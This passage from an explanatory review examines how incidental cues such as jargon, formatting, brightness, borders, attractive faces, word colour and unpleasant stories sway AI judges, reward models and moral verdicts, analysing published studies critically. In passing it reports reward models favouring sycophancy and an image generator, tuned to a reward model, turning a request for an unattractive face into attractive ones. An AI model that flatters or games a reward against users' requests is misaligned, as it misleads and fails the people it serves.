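Jargon followed a different pattern. When only one answer in the training data contained jargon, people chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. In the controlled pairs, which isolated jargon from other features, they chose it only 20.9 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features in ordinary answers often occur together with others, while the rewriting made each one more noticeable. For instance, an expert's answer may contain both technical terms and better information. Raters who chose it for the information would still teach the reward model that technical terms go with good answers.

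If that is what happened, a reward model can pick up a cue from preference data even when the cue never influenced its raters. A model could therefore learn to associate dirt with wrongdoing from preference data as well as from pretraining.

### Retraining, and the choice of a target

The researchers then tried to remove the preferences. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, had a language model add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The training data now included many examples in which the feature appeared only in the rejected answer.

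Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Overall performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, and the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0.

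Retraining overcorrected for the other two features. Miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The reward models had already matched people on lists and had favoured sycophancy slightly less than people did, so training them to favour either less widened the gap. Both rises are uncertain, since their intervals include zero.

Calling this an overcorrection assumes that the human skew is the ideal, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do. By their standard, a judge that prefers lists about 90 per cent of the time is right to do so because people have the same preference. Retraining reduced that preference by about 10 points, which by the same standard made the judge worse.

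If the judge is meant to pick the more accurate answer, and both contain the same facts, the list is an incidental cue. An ideal judge would rate the answers equally, and the same 10-point reduction would be a small improvement. But if the judge is meant to pick the answer that is easier to read, the formatting is relevant and people's preferences are good evidence of which answer that is. A developer has to decide what the judge is for before judging whether matching people is a success.

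Developers have trained several newer reward models to have no length bias, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds signs that these models now score long answers slightly too low. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. It lists several biases that persist in leading reward models, including sensitivity to an answer's position and to redundant blank space.

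*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a stricter test, with pairs of answers where appearance and human preference conflict. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A judge that goes by length and formatting will fail on these pairs, though it might often agree with people on ordinary pairs by luck.

### Brightness, borders and beauty filters

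Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can judge how well a generated picture matches its instruction. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether editing a picture could raise its score without improving the match. The researchers used 500 generated pictures, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To get a wide range of scores, they changed some details of the instructions before generating the pictures, so a request for three flamingos might produce four.

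Eight judges scored each picture from 0 to 5, before and after several edits. These included changing the brightness, adding black borders and applying gamma correction, which mainly changes the middle tones. For pictures of people, the researchers also used a beauty filter that made faces more conventionally attractive.

The paper mostly reports percentage changes, which can look large because many scores started low. For example, LLaVA-1.5's average score for brightened pictures of people rose by 15.8 per cent, but only from 0.67 to 0.77 on a five-point scale. The table below converts the paper's results into points. The first three columns are averages over the five kinds of picture, and the last covers only pictures of people.

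| Judge | Brightness | Gamma | Black borders | Beauty filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
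| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.15 |

The effects varied somewhat with the kind of picture. Averaged over the eight judges, borders added 0.10 points for indoor scenes but 0.04 for illustrations, and gamma correction added between 0.04 points for illustrations and 0.08 for animals. Brightness added 0.08 or 0.09 for every kind. Individual judges' scores sometimes changed more. Borders raised GPT-4.1-mini's average for indoor scenes from 1.38 to 1.61, and brightness raised LLaVA-OneVision's average for illustrations from 3.73 to 4.09. But borders lowered GPT-4o's average for pictures of people from 1.14 to 1.07.

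Even these small effects are probably overestimates. The researchers tried 16 settings each for brightness and gamma, and seven border widths, then reported the most effective one for each judge and kind of picture. If scores varied only by chance, the best of 16 edited versions would still outscore the original in 16 out of 17 cases, and the best of seven would do so in seven out of eight. Across eight judges and five kinds of picture, chance alone would therefore produce about 38 increases out of 40 for brightness and 35 for borders, compared with the 35 and 33 that the paper reports.

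The brightness settings don't show a clear preference for brighter pictures either. Two of the 16 settings made pictures darker, and one of those two was the most effective in six of the 40 cases, close to the five expected by chance. Some of the larger changes may well be real, especially for the LLaVA models, but it is hard to tell which without margins of error.

The beauty filter is a better test because it had only one version. Four judges scored the filtered pictures higher and four scored them lower, and the average change was close to zero. The largest increase was only 0.07 points, although Hwang and colleagues write that some judges have "a marked preference" for filtered faces.

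Human raters for this set of pictures assessed only how well each one matched its instruction, but the judges' prompt also asked about "quality" and "coherence", and a brighter picture might fairly score higher for quality. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes had almost no effect. The increase from brightness went from 5.9 to 6.2 per cent, and the increase from borders went from 10.4 to 10.1 per cent.

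### Black borders and the checkerboard

The borders resemble the checkerboard background from the Heinz experiment, since both surround the item without changing it. But the checkerboard was supposed to push verdicts away from the middle of the scale, while Hwang and colleagues looked only for higher scores. Most of the pictures had average scores below 2.5, the middle of the judges' scale. If borders made judges more extreme, these averages should usually have fallen, but most rose towards the middle, unlike the result claimed for people. A proper comparison would need the individual scores, because an average can rise while the scores spread out.

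The checkerboard theory relied on a figure of speech, but a border can directly change how a vision model processes a picture. Such models typically resize a picture and divide it into small patches, so a border can change how large an object appears and which patches it falls into. An AI judge might therefore be sensitive to borders even though thousands of people showed no detectable sensitivity to the checkerboard.

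### Tests of later judges

All the judges in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which all came out in late 2025. The judges gave a score from 1 to 10 to a written answer to a question about a picture. They then scored the same answer again after the researchers had altered the picture in ways that kept its meaning, such as changing its brightness or contrast.

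They measured stability by dividing the size of each change in score by the largest possible change, then subtracting the average from 1, so a perfectly stable judge would get 1. Gemini 3 Pro got 0.889, GPT-5.1 got 0.867 and Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning mode on, got 0.842. For an answer that first scored 8 out of 10, these figures would correspond to average changes of about 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 points.

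These are absolute shifts, so they include random variation. Lee and colleagues ran each test three times, and the variance between runs was 0.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 and 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the variation follows a bell curve, two runs of Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 on the same unaltered picture would differ by about 0.9 points on average, which could account for nearly all of the change in both models. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.5 would differ by only about 0.5 points, so at least some of its change probably came from the altered pictures. This rough calculation suggests that brightness and contrast influence some of these judges less than their stability scores imply.

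LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small model trained as a judge, gave almost the same scores on every run, yet its stability was only 0.869. Nearly all of the variation in its scores must have come from differences between the pictures. A judge can therefore score the same picture consistently and still be sensitive to an incidental cue.

### Bright colours and attractive faces

Reward models for image generation have a more direct influence, because developers use them to train the models that make pictures. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. They trained two inpainting models on the choices of different reward models and compared the results. HPSv2 favoured bright lighting, vivid colours and a lot of detail, while PickScore favoured dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions.

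Shen and colleagues inferred this contrast from sample pictures and did not measure brightness. Developers trained both reward models on hundreds of thousands of human choices, so if people simply liked bright pictures, both models should have favoured them. The difference probably has more to do with which pictures each group of people compared, what instructions they had, or how the developers built the models.

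The effect of a reward model's preference also depended on the model being trained. The inpainting model BrushNet already made vibrant pictures, and training it with the reward model HPSv2 made them unnaturally vivid. FLUX.1 Fill, another inpainting model, made plainer pictures, and training with HPSv2 improved them. Averaging the rankings of several reward models gave more balanced results with both.

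*Lost in Read-out* (2026) did measure colour, comparing human ratings of photographs with those of five vision-language models. In one large collection, human ratings had almost no correlation with colourfulness (−0.02) but a strong one with sharpness (0.60). The models' answers gave too much weight to colour and too little to sharpness.

The researchers also trained a simple predictor on the models' internal activity just before they answered. It made both errors to a lesser degree, so the models seem to have had better information about quality than their answers reflected. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is evidence of a colour preference that people didn't share.

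Developers can make a preference for surface features such as brightness less likely during training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million votes. Its developers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the pictures while keeping the votes the same, which makes these features less useful for predicting a vote.

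By contrast, the reward models and people both prefer attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality, and more strongly when they asked for aesthetic preference. However, people rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so liking a picture may have raised its rating.

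The researchers then edited 40 facial features separately and scored the results with seven models. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences, with values from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. It didn't stand out in the two comparison models, including CLIP, which was the starting point for many of the others. This suggests that the preference came from the human preference data rather than pretraining.

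AI judges' bias toward attractive faces can also override what a user asks for. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", one image generator made faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When researchers adjusted the generator to raise its score from HPSv2.1, an AI judge of images, the average rose to 0.87. The researchers could largely remove the link between attractiveness and scores afterwards. For one set of generated faces, a simple correction reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09.

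### Red and green words

The colour of a word can also change a model's reading of a sentence. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, showed four small vision-language models pictures of 100 short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, such as one calling a system excellent but its design terrible. The models labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers scored these labels +1, 0 or −1.

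Colouring the positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average by up to 0.42, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. For two LLaVA models, the changes were at most 0.06. As with the brightness tests, these are the largest effects among many colour settings, but that selection is unlikely to explain effects as large as Qwen's.

The models may have learned that green means good and red means bad, but a coloured word also stands out from the black text around it. In a test of CLIP, green moved the model's internal representation of a word towards "positive", while blue moved it away. Yet colouring the positive words blue still made Qwen's verdicts more positive, so emphasis probably explains at least part of the effect.

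## Unpleasant stories and pictures placed before a moral question

In the closest AI counterpart to the human priming experiments, Shaw and colleagues placed short emotional stories and pictures before moral questions.

### The stories, pictures and questions

The researchers chose 30 stories and 30 pictures. Ten of each were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. The stories came from a database of short personal narratives that people had rated from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), and the researchers rewrote them to address the reader as "you". In one unpleasant story, you are waiting at a train station when a drunk man who stinks of urine grabs your sleeve. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. The pictures included garbage, a wall and beautiful scenery.

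The researchers removed stories that involved deaths, had a moral lesson or changed mood partway through. They also left out pictures of people, animals and extreme events such as a nuclear explosion. They acknowledge that moral irrelevance depends on the context. In the train station story, for example, a stranger grabbing your sleeve has no bearing on whether you should return a lost wallet, but it might affect whether you should stop for the next stranger who approaches you.

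The questions came from three collections. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced one of them, MoralChoice, which describes a situation and asks the model which of two actions it would take. In its 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In its 680 ambiguous scenarios, both actions break a common moral rule, as in the choice between respecting and refusing a relative's wish for assisted suicide.

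Norm Bank is a set of 1.7 million crowdworker judgments of everyday situations, from the project behind *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Shaw and colleagues had models rate 500 of these situations as good, acceptable or wrong. Of the three collections, this is the closest to an AI judge's usual work, because the model evaluates somebody else's behaviour in a few words. The third collection was 250 long posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault.

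Four language models answered all the questions with the stories placed before them: three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) and OpenAI's more capable GPT-4.1, from 2025. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each possible answer.

### Clear and ambiguous choices

In the ambiguous scenarios, the absolute shift was between 10 and 21 percentage points. A model that would have respected the relative's wish 60 per cent of the time might do so 45 or 75 per cent of the time after reading a story.

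But the neutral stories had almost as much effect as the unpleasant ones. GPT-4.1's answers shifted by 10.2 points after neutral stories and 11.4 after unpleasant ones, and Qwen's by 20.2 and 20.4. Most of the change therefore had little to do with emotion. The signed shift doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, because neither action is clearly right.

The clear scenarios do have a right answer. The table shows how likely each model was to choose it, in per cent.

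| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 |

Unpleasant stories made Llama about 30 points less likely to choose the right action than no story did. But neutral stories, such as one about brushing hair, made it 21 points less likely, so the unpleasantness itself accounts for only about 9 points. The comparison with neutral stories better matches the human experiments, where the control group also drank something or solved a puzzle. For the other three models, the difference between unpleasant and neutral stories was between 1 and 3.4 points. After correction for the number of tests, this difference was significant only for Qwen and, barely, for Llama.

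Pleasant stories made no significant difference compared with neutral ones. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since three of the models already chose the right action at least 97 per cent of the time.

Pictures had weaker effects than stories. The researchers tested pictures on MoralChoice with three models that accept images. Unpleasant pictures made the right action 0.5 to 1.4 points less likely than neutral pictures did, a small but significant difference for each model. Llama-3.2-11B took both the picture and story tests. Compared with no distractor, unpleasant stories made the right action 7 points less likely, and unpleasant pictures made it 2.6 points less likely.

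### Why a dull story changes the answer

Other experiments suggest why irrelevant text can affect language models even when it has no emotional content. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, gave models the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front of it lowered the raw score for "Berlin", and a longer sentence about computers lowered it further.

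The researchers traced part of the loss to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. When the extra sentence was present, these heads directed some of their attention to it and passed on less of the information in the question that supported the answer. Blocking about ten heads per model from reading the extra text recovered an average of 57 per cent of the lost accuracy across four tasks. The tasks did not involve moral questions, but a story about a hairdo could divert attention from a moral question in the same way.

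Neutral text can also push answers in a consistent direction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated encyclopedia passages to yes-or-no questions about pictures. For each question, they calculated a margin, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A simple formula predicted most of the change:

new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

For LLaVA-1.5 on one set of questions, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. A margin of 1, or a 73 per cent chance of "yes", would fall to −0.5, or 38 per cent, and the answer would flip. A margin of 4 would fall to 1.15, which lowers the chance of "yes" from 98 to 76 per cent but leaves the answer the same. Only answers with margins between 0 and about 1.9 would flip. Few questions fell in that range, and just 2.3 per cent of the model's answers changed.

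If the same is true of moral questions, that would help explain why most of the models shifted more in ambiguous scenarios, where they start close to the boundary. It also means a consistent shift isn't enough to show that a story's emotional content caused it.

### Everyday acts and Reddit disputes

The neutral comparison leads to a different conclusion for Norm Bank. This table shows the average probability of the verdict "wrong", in per cent.

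| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.3 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 86.5 |

Unpleasant stories made all four models harsher than neutral stories did, by 24 to 53 points, and each difference was significant. Averaged over the models, all ten unpleasant stories increased "wrong" verdicts and nine of the ten pleasant ones reduced them, so the effect didn't depend on one or two especially nasty stories.

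The models' figures are probabilities of a verdict and the human ones are ratings of severity, so they aren't directly comparable, but the effect on the models looks far stronger than any in the large human studies of disgust.

Gemma condemned almost every situation, a rise of 48 points compared with no story. Its probability of calling a situation good fell from 28 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A content filter that relied on verdicts like these would block almost every situation.

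Shaw and colleagues' claim that effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1 holds for MoralChoice and most of the Reddit verdicts, but not for Norm Bank, where GPT-4.1's "wrong" verdicts rose by 31 points, about as much as Llama's and more than Qwen's.

One possible reason for such large effects is that the models were partly judging the story. The situations in Norm Bank are short, while a story can fill a paragraph. If a model reads about a drunk man grabbing someone's sleeve and then evaluates "mowing the lawn", its verdict of "wrong" may be about the man. The experiment can't distinguish this confusion from a harsher view of lawn-mowing. Asking the models to name the act they had judged would help.

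On the Reddit posts, the stories still shifted verdicts by up to 28 points in absolute terms, but in no consistent direction. After unpleasant stories, Qwen became more lenient, with its probability of blaming the person who wrote the post falling from 55 to 37 per cent. GPT-4.1 seemed to become harsher, as its probability of finding only the other party at fault fell from 90 to 81 per cent, but this change was not significant. Llama's average verdicts hardly changed.

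Shaw and colleagues suggest that the effect becomes less predictable when a post already contains a lot of irrelevant detail. The choice of verdicts may also matter, because the two main options blame either the writer or the other person, and a general push towards condemnation could favour either one.

The models also wrote a short explanation of each Reddit verdict. The researchers used a classifier to check whether the explanations appealed to different values, such as fairness or loyalty, after different stories. The averages typically changed by less than 2 points, so a reader would probably not notice from the explanations that a story had influenced the verdict.

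### Size, training, instructions and reasoning

The researchers used the clear MoralChoice scenarios to look for factors that might make models less sensitive. In the Qwen family, larger models were less sensitive. Compared with no story, unpleasant stories lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 14 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's, the largest, by 1.4.

Gemma didn't follow this pattern. The version with 27 billion parameters lost 11 points, while the 4-billion version lost only 2. Neutral stories had almost no effect on the larger model, so it was responding to the unpleasantness and not just to extra text. The smallest Gemma showed no loss, but this isn't good evidence of robustness, because it chose the right action only about half the time to begin with and a judge that answers at random can also show no loss.

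Instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, increased the absolute shift after unpleasant stories from 7 to 31 points in Llama but reduced it in Gemma and Qwen. However, it widened the gap between neutral and unpleasant stories in all three families, including from 1.5 to 3.4 points in Qwen. Tuning may therefore make some models less sensitive to extra text in general but more sensitive to what the text describes.

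Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context made little difference. The gap between neutral and unpleasant stories shrank slightly for Llama, Qwen and GPT-4.1, but grew from 2.3 to 3.3 points for Gemma.

Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering didn't narrow the gap either. It was 4.4 points with reasoning and 3.5 without. This test covered one small model and two stories of each kind per scenario, so it is weak evidence about models with stronger reasoning.

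### Is the model predicting what an upset person would do?

Qwen's written reasoning suggests another explanation, which is that it may have treated the story as evidence about the person making the choice. After a story about a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, it wrote that this experience might affect the user's decision and that the user might be in a bad mood.

In the MoralChoice experiment, the model reads that something unpleasant happened to "you" and that "later" you face a choice, and is then asked which action you would take. This can fairly be read as a request to predict what a person would do next, in which case their mood is relevant. Their mood is an incidental cue only if the question is what they ought to do.

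Language models get a lot of practice at this kind of prediction. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, a story about "you" could change which character the model simulates. Shaw and colleagues add that written accounts of bad experiences may often excuse bad behaviour, so a model trained on them would predict that an upset character will behave worse. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their theory explains what AI assistants do.

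There is more direct evidence that a model's moral answers depend on the role it is playing. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models gave different moral scores depending on whether they were told to imagine being the narrator of a dilemma or the narrator's opponent. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave 15 models a moral questionnaire and found that their answers varied with their assigned persona, such as a percussionist or a chef.

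Role-play can't explain everything. Neutral stories had a large effect on Llama, although a person who has just brushed out a hairdo has no obvious reason to abandon a hit-and-run victim. Role-play is also a weaker explanation for the Norm Bank results, because the model had to evaluate an act, not choose one. It might have been role-playing a judge in a bad mood, but the human evidence suggests that disgusted judges are hardly any harsher than usual. If the models were predicting people, they were predicting fictional characters, whose moods affect their actions much more than real people's do.

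A fairly simple experiment could test this explanation by making the story about a stranger instead of "you" and asking which action was right. Role-play should then have much less effect. Shaw and colleagues always used the second person. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) attached emotions to the narrator of the situation being judged, which is a different test.

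### Words and moods that leak into the answer

The effect might not require a character. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". The paper calls this semantic leakage, meaning that a word in the prompt influences the answer more than it should. Many school buses are yellow, but liking the colour is almost no evidence of what someone's job is.

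To measure this leakage, the researchers wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant concept and paired each with a similar prompt that left it out. For example, they compared how a model completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and "His favorite food is". If the first answer was closer in meaning to "koalas", as "eucalyptus leaves" would be, they counted it as a leak. A model with no leakage would score 50 per cent, because either answer would be equally likely to be closer. All 13 models scored between 61 and 86 per cent, depending on how similarity was measured. The instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than the pretrained ones.

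*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) describes this sort of association as a by-product of what models learn in training and points out that it can make writing richer. An AI judge, however, needs to keep such associations out of its verdict.

Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) found in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* that the tone of a prompt can leak into a language model's output as well as its meaning, which they call expression leakage. They put sentences such as "I lost my keys on the way here" before an unrelated fragment, such as "Her passion is", and had a model complete it. A separate classifier then checked whether the completion had moved towards the mood of the added sentence. On hand-written prompts, it had done so 65 to 77 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would again mean no leakage. Negative sentences leaked more than positive ones, which resembles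 the stronger effect of unpleasant stories on moral choices. These rates measure how often the tone shifted but not by how much.

Expression leakage could explain the Norm Bank results if an unpleasant story makes any negative answer more likely, including "wrong". The models chose between randomly assigned letters, so the story would have to make them favour an option for its meaning, rather than simply prompt another negative word. Shaw and colleagues leave open whether their results are just expression leakage or whether moral judgments are especially sensitive.

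There is also evidence that the mood of earlier text can carry over inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two messages about an anniversary party. One said the marriage had been really good lately and the other said it had been really hard, but both described the party in the same words. The model's internal representation of happiness remained higher in the first version even while it processed those shared words, and the difference was especially clear just before it replied.

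A troubled marriage is relevant to advice about an anniversary party, so this isn't a mistake. But a similar process could let a foul smell in a story affect an unrelated verdict. The researchers found no sign of a lasting mood in the model. Its emotion representations mostly tracked what was relevant to the current passage, and the model could refer back to earlier ones when needed.

As with the moral stories, telling a model to ignore the irrelevant text doesn't reliably stop the leakage. When Köprü and colleagues tried this, the leakage rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 65 to 60 per cent on the handwritten prompts but rose from 66 to 70 per cent on a larger, automatically generated set.

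A stronger instruction can create the opposite problem. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models had to write a short story without revealing a secret word, but hints of it still appeared. When told to avoid any related themes or imagery, most models steered so far from the word that guessers did worse than chance, though a guesser who expected this could sometimes use the avoidance as a clue. An AI judge firmly told to disregard a disgusting story might overcorrect in the same way and become too lenient.

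## Disgust and other emotions induced in language models

A story about a drunk stranger can make a model harsher, but it also adds events that the model may confuse with the act it is judging. Two groups of researchers used more direct methods. One added a few words about how the narrator felt, and the other told models to feel an emotion or altered their internal calculations. Disgust made models harsher in both studies, even though it hardly affects people's verdicts in large experiments.

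### A few words about the narrator's feelings

For *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang took 4,678 contested situations from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. GPT-5.1 then wrote two new versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one. For instance, someone who buys a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter does so "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse", with no explanation of the feeling. Seven models rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

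The table shows the average change from the original version, in points. Relief and remorse often had the opposite effect to other emotions of their kind, so the last two columns exclude them.

| Model | Positive | Negative | Positive, without relief | Negative, without remorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +1.24 | −1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +1.24 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.90 | −0.04 |
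| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +1.01 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.60 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.23 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | +0.01 | −0.37 |

Saim and Jiang describe a general pattern in which positive emotions make an act more acceptable and negative emotions make it less so. Only four of the seven models showed this pattern when all the emotions were included. With relief and remorse excluded, all seven did, though GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to negative emotions and Gemini 3 Flash hardly responded to positive ones.

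GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average shifts, but their ratings were less steady than those averages suggest. GPT-5.1's average drop after negative emotions was 0.24 points, or 0.47 when remorse, which offset the other emotions, is excluded. Individual ratings also moved in both directions. The standard deviation of the changes after negative emotions was 0.79 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.10 for Gemini 3 Flash, although some of that may be random variation. The pattern is clearer for Qwen-3-30B, which had an average change of only +0.15 points but a standard deviation of 1.75.

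Positive and negative emotions both changed Llama-3.1-8B's ratings more on situations where most people agree than on contested ones. On the situations where most people agree, ratings rose by 1.18 points with positive emotions and fell by 0.87 with negative ones.

The rating prompt probably enlarged all of these shifts. The model saw the three versions together, with an instruction to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", which implies that acceptability should change. The model also had to write a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. An AI judge would normally see only one version, without such a hint.

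Saim and Jiang also tested 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner might be reasonable on an anniversary but unreasonable after cheating on him. All four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions. An emotion caused a reversal if it changed which kind of claim had the higher average rating. Negative emotions caused reversals in 20 per cent of groups for Llama-3.1-8B and 19 per cent for Qwen-3-8B, but in only 3 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

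These figures include cases where the emotion corrected a model that had ranked the claims wrongly, so they are not quite error rates. The researchers also measured how often an emotion narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims. This measure is harder to interpret, because random changes could narrow the gap in up to about half of the groups. The highest figure for negative emotions was 58 per cent of groups, for Gemini 3 Flash.

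### Do people respond differently?

To compare the models with people, Saim and Jiang had four annotators rate 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. Positive emotions raised the average rating by 0.20 points and negative emotions by 0.25. The researchers concluded that people don't show the systematic shifts found in models.

Four people are too few to support that conclusion. Their average ratings changed by −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85 after negative emotions. If they are treated as a random sample of raters, the 95 per cent interval for the mean change runs from about −0.5 to +1.0. This excludes a drop as large as Qwen-3-8B's, but the drops for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash fall well inside it. For positive emotions, the interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.6, which includes the changes for three of the seven models. Like the human raters, Qwen-3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B gave higher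 average ratings with both kinds of emotion.

Remorse may explain much of the surprising increase in human ratings. All four annotators found acts more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse, and so did most of the models. Saim and Jiang recalculated the models' averages without remorse, but not the annotators'. If remorse appeared in a sixth of the negative versions and raised human ratings by 1.5 points, it would account for the whole increase of 0.25, and the other negative emotions would have had no net effect.

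Seeing all three versions could also have affected the annotators' ratings. Annotators who noticed that only the feeling had changed might have deliberately repeated their rating, or decided that the feeling must matter. Showing each annotator only one version would avoid this, but it would require many more annotators.

A larger sample wouldn't show which response is right, because the narrator's emotion is often morally relevant. A remorseful person recognises that they may have done wrong, while a person who enjoys hurting someone seems callous. Some of the rewritten situations gave the narrator a motive by beginning with "Out of" and an emotion. Cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet out of anger is arguably worse than doing it out of love. A model that rates the two differently may be responding to a relevant fact, so these shifts don't measure sensitivity to incidental cues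 alone.

### Telling a model to feel disgust

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced the emotion in the model instead of the narrator. They tested several open models but mostly analysed Qwen3-4B, which can write out its reasoning before answering.

They induced emotions in two ways. In emotional prompting, the model read an instruction to pretend to be a person feeling the emotion, along with examples of what such a person might say. In activation steering, the researchers left the prompt alone and changed the model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes each word:

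new activations = old activations + β × v / ‖v‖

Here v is a direction that separates emotional text from neutral text, ‖v‖ is its length, and β sets the strength of the change. The researchers found v for disgust by training a simple classifier on the model's activations from text that people had labelled by emotion. In the main tests of Qwen3-4B, they set β to 35 and altered two of the model's layers.

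The moral test used short descriptions of harmful, unfair or impure acts, including the six stories from the first hypnosis experiment. For each, the model chose how strongly it agreed that the act was wrong and that it deserved punishment. The condemnation score was the average of those two answers. Each question appeared with the answer options in both orders, so that a preference for the first option would not distort the result.

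Both methods of inducing disgust raised condemnation. The models still condemned acts more when they rated them as more harmful. But Tak and colleagues compared disgust only with a neutral condition. Another unpleasant emotion might have had the same effect, just as ice water made people's judgments harsher in the experiment by Olatunji and colleagues.

Anger made Qwen3-4B recommend harsher punishment for negligence and other wrongdoing. Anger induced by activation steering tended to increase blame and punishment when models reasoned in writing first, but turning the reasoning off weakened or reversed the effect in some models. This gives some reason to doubt that reasoning would protect an AI judge from emotional cues.

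### Applying a theory of how emotions work

The models' written reasoning suggests that the two methods work differently. Prompted models often reasoned about the emotion as part of the task. In one example, Qwen3-4B was told to pretend to be afraid and asked which of two actions was morally better. Option A would certainly save one life. Option B had a 25 per cent chance of saving five lives and a 75 per cent chance of saving three. B saves more lives either way, and the model calculated that it would save 3.5 on average. But it reasoned that "the fear of uncertainty might lead to choosing A", and chose A.

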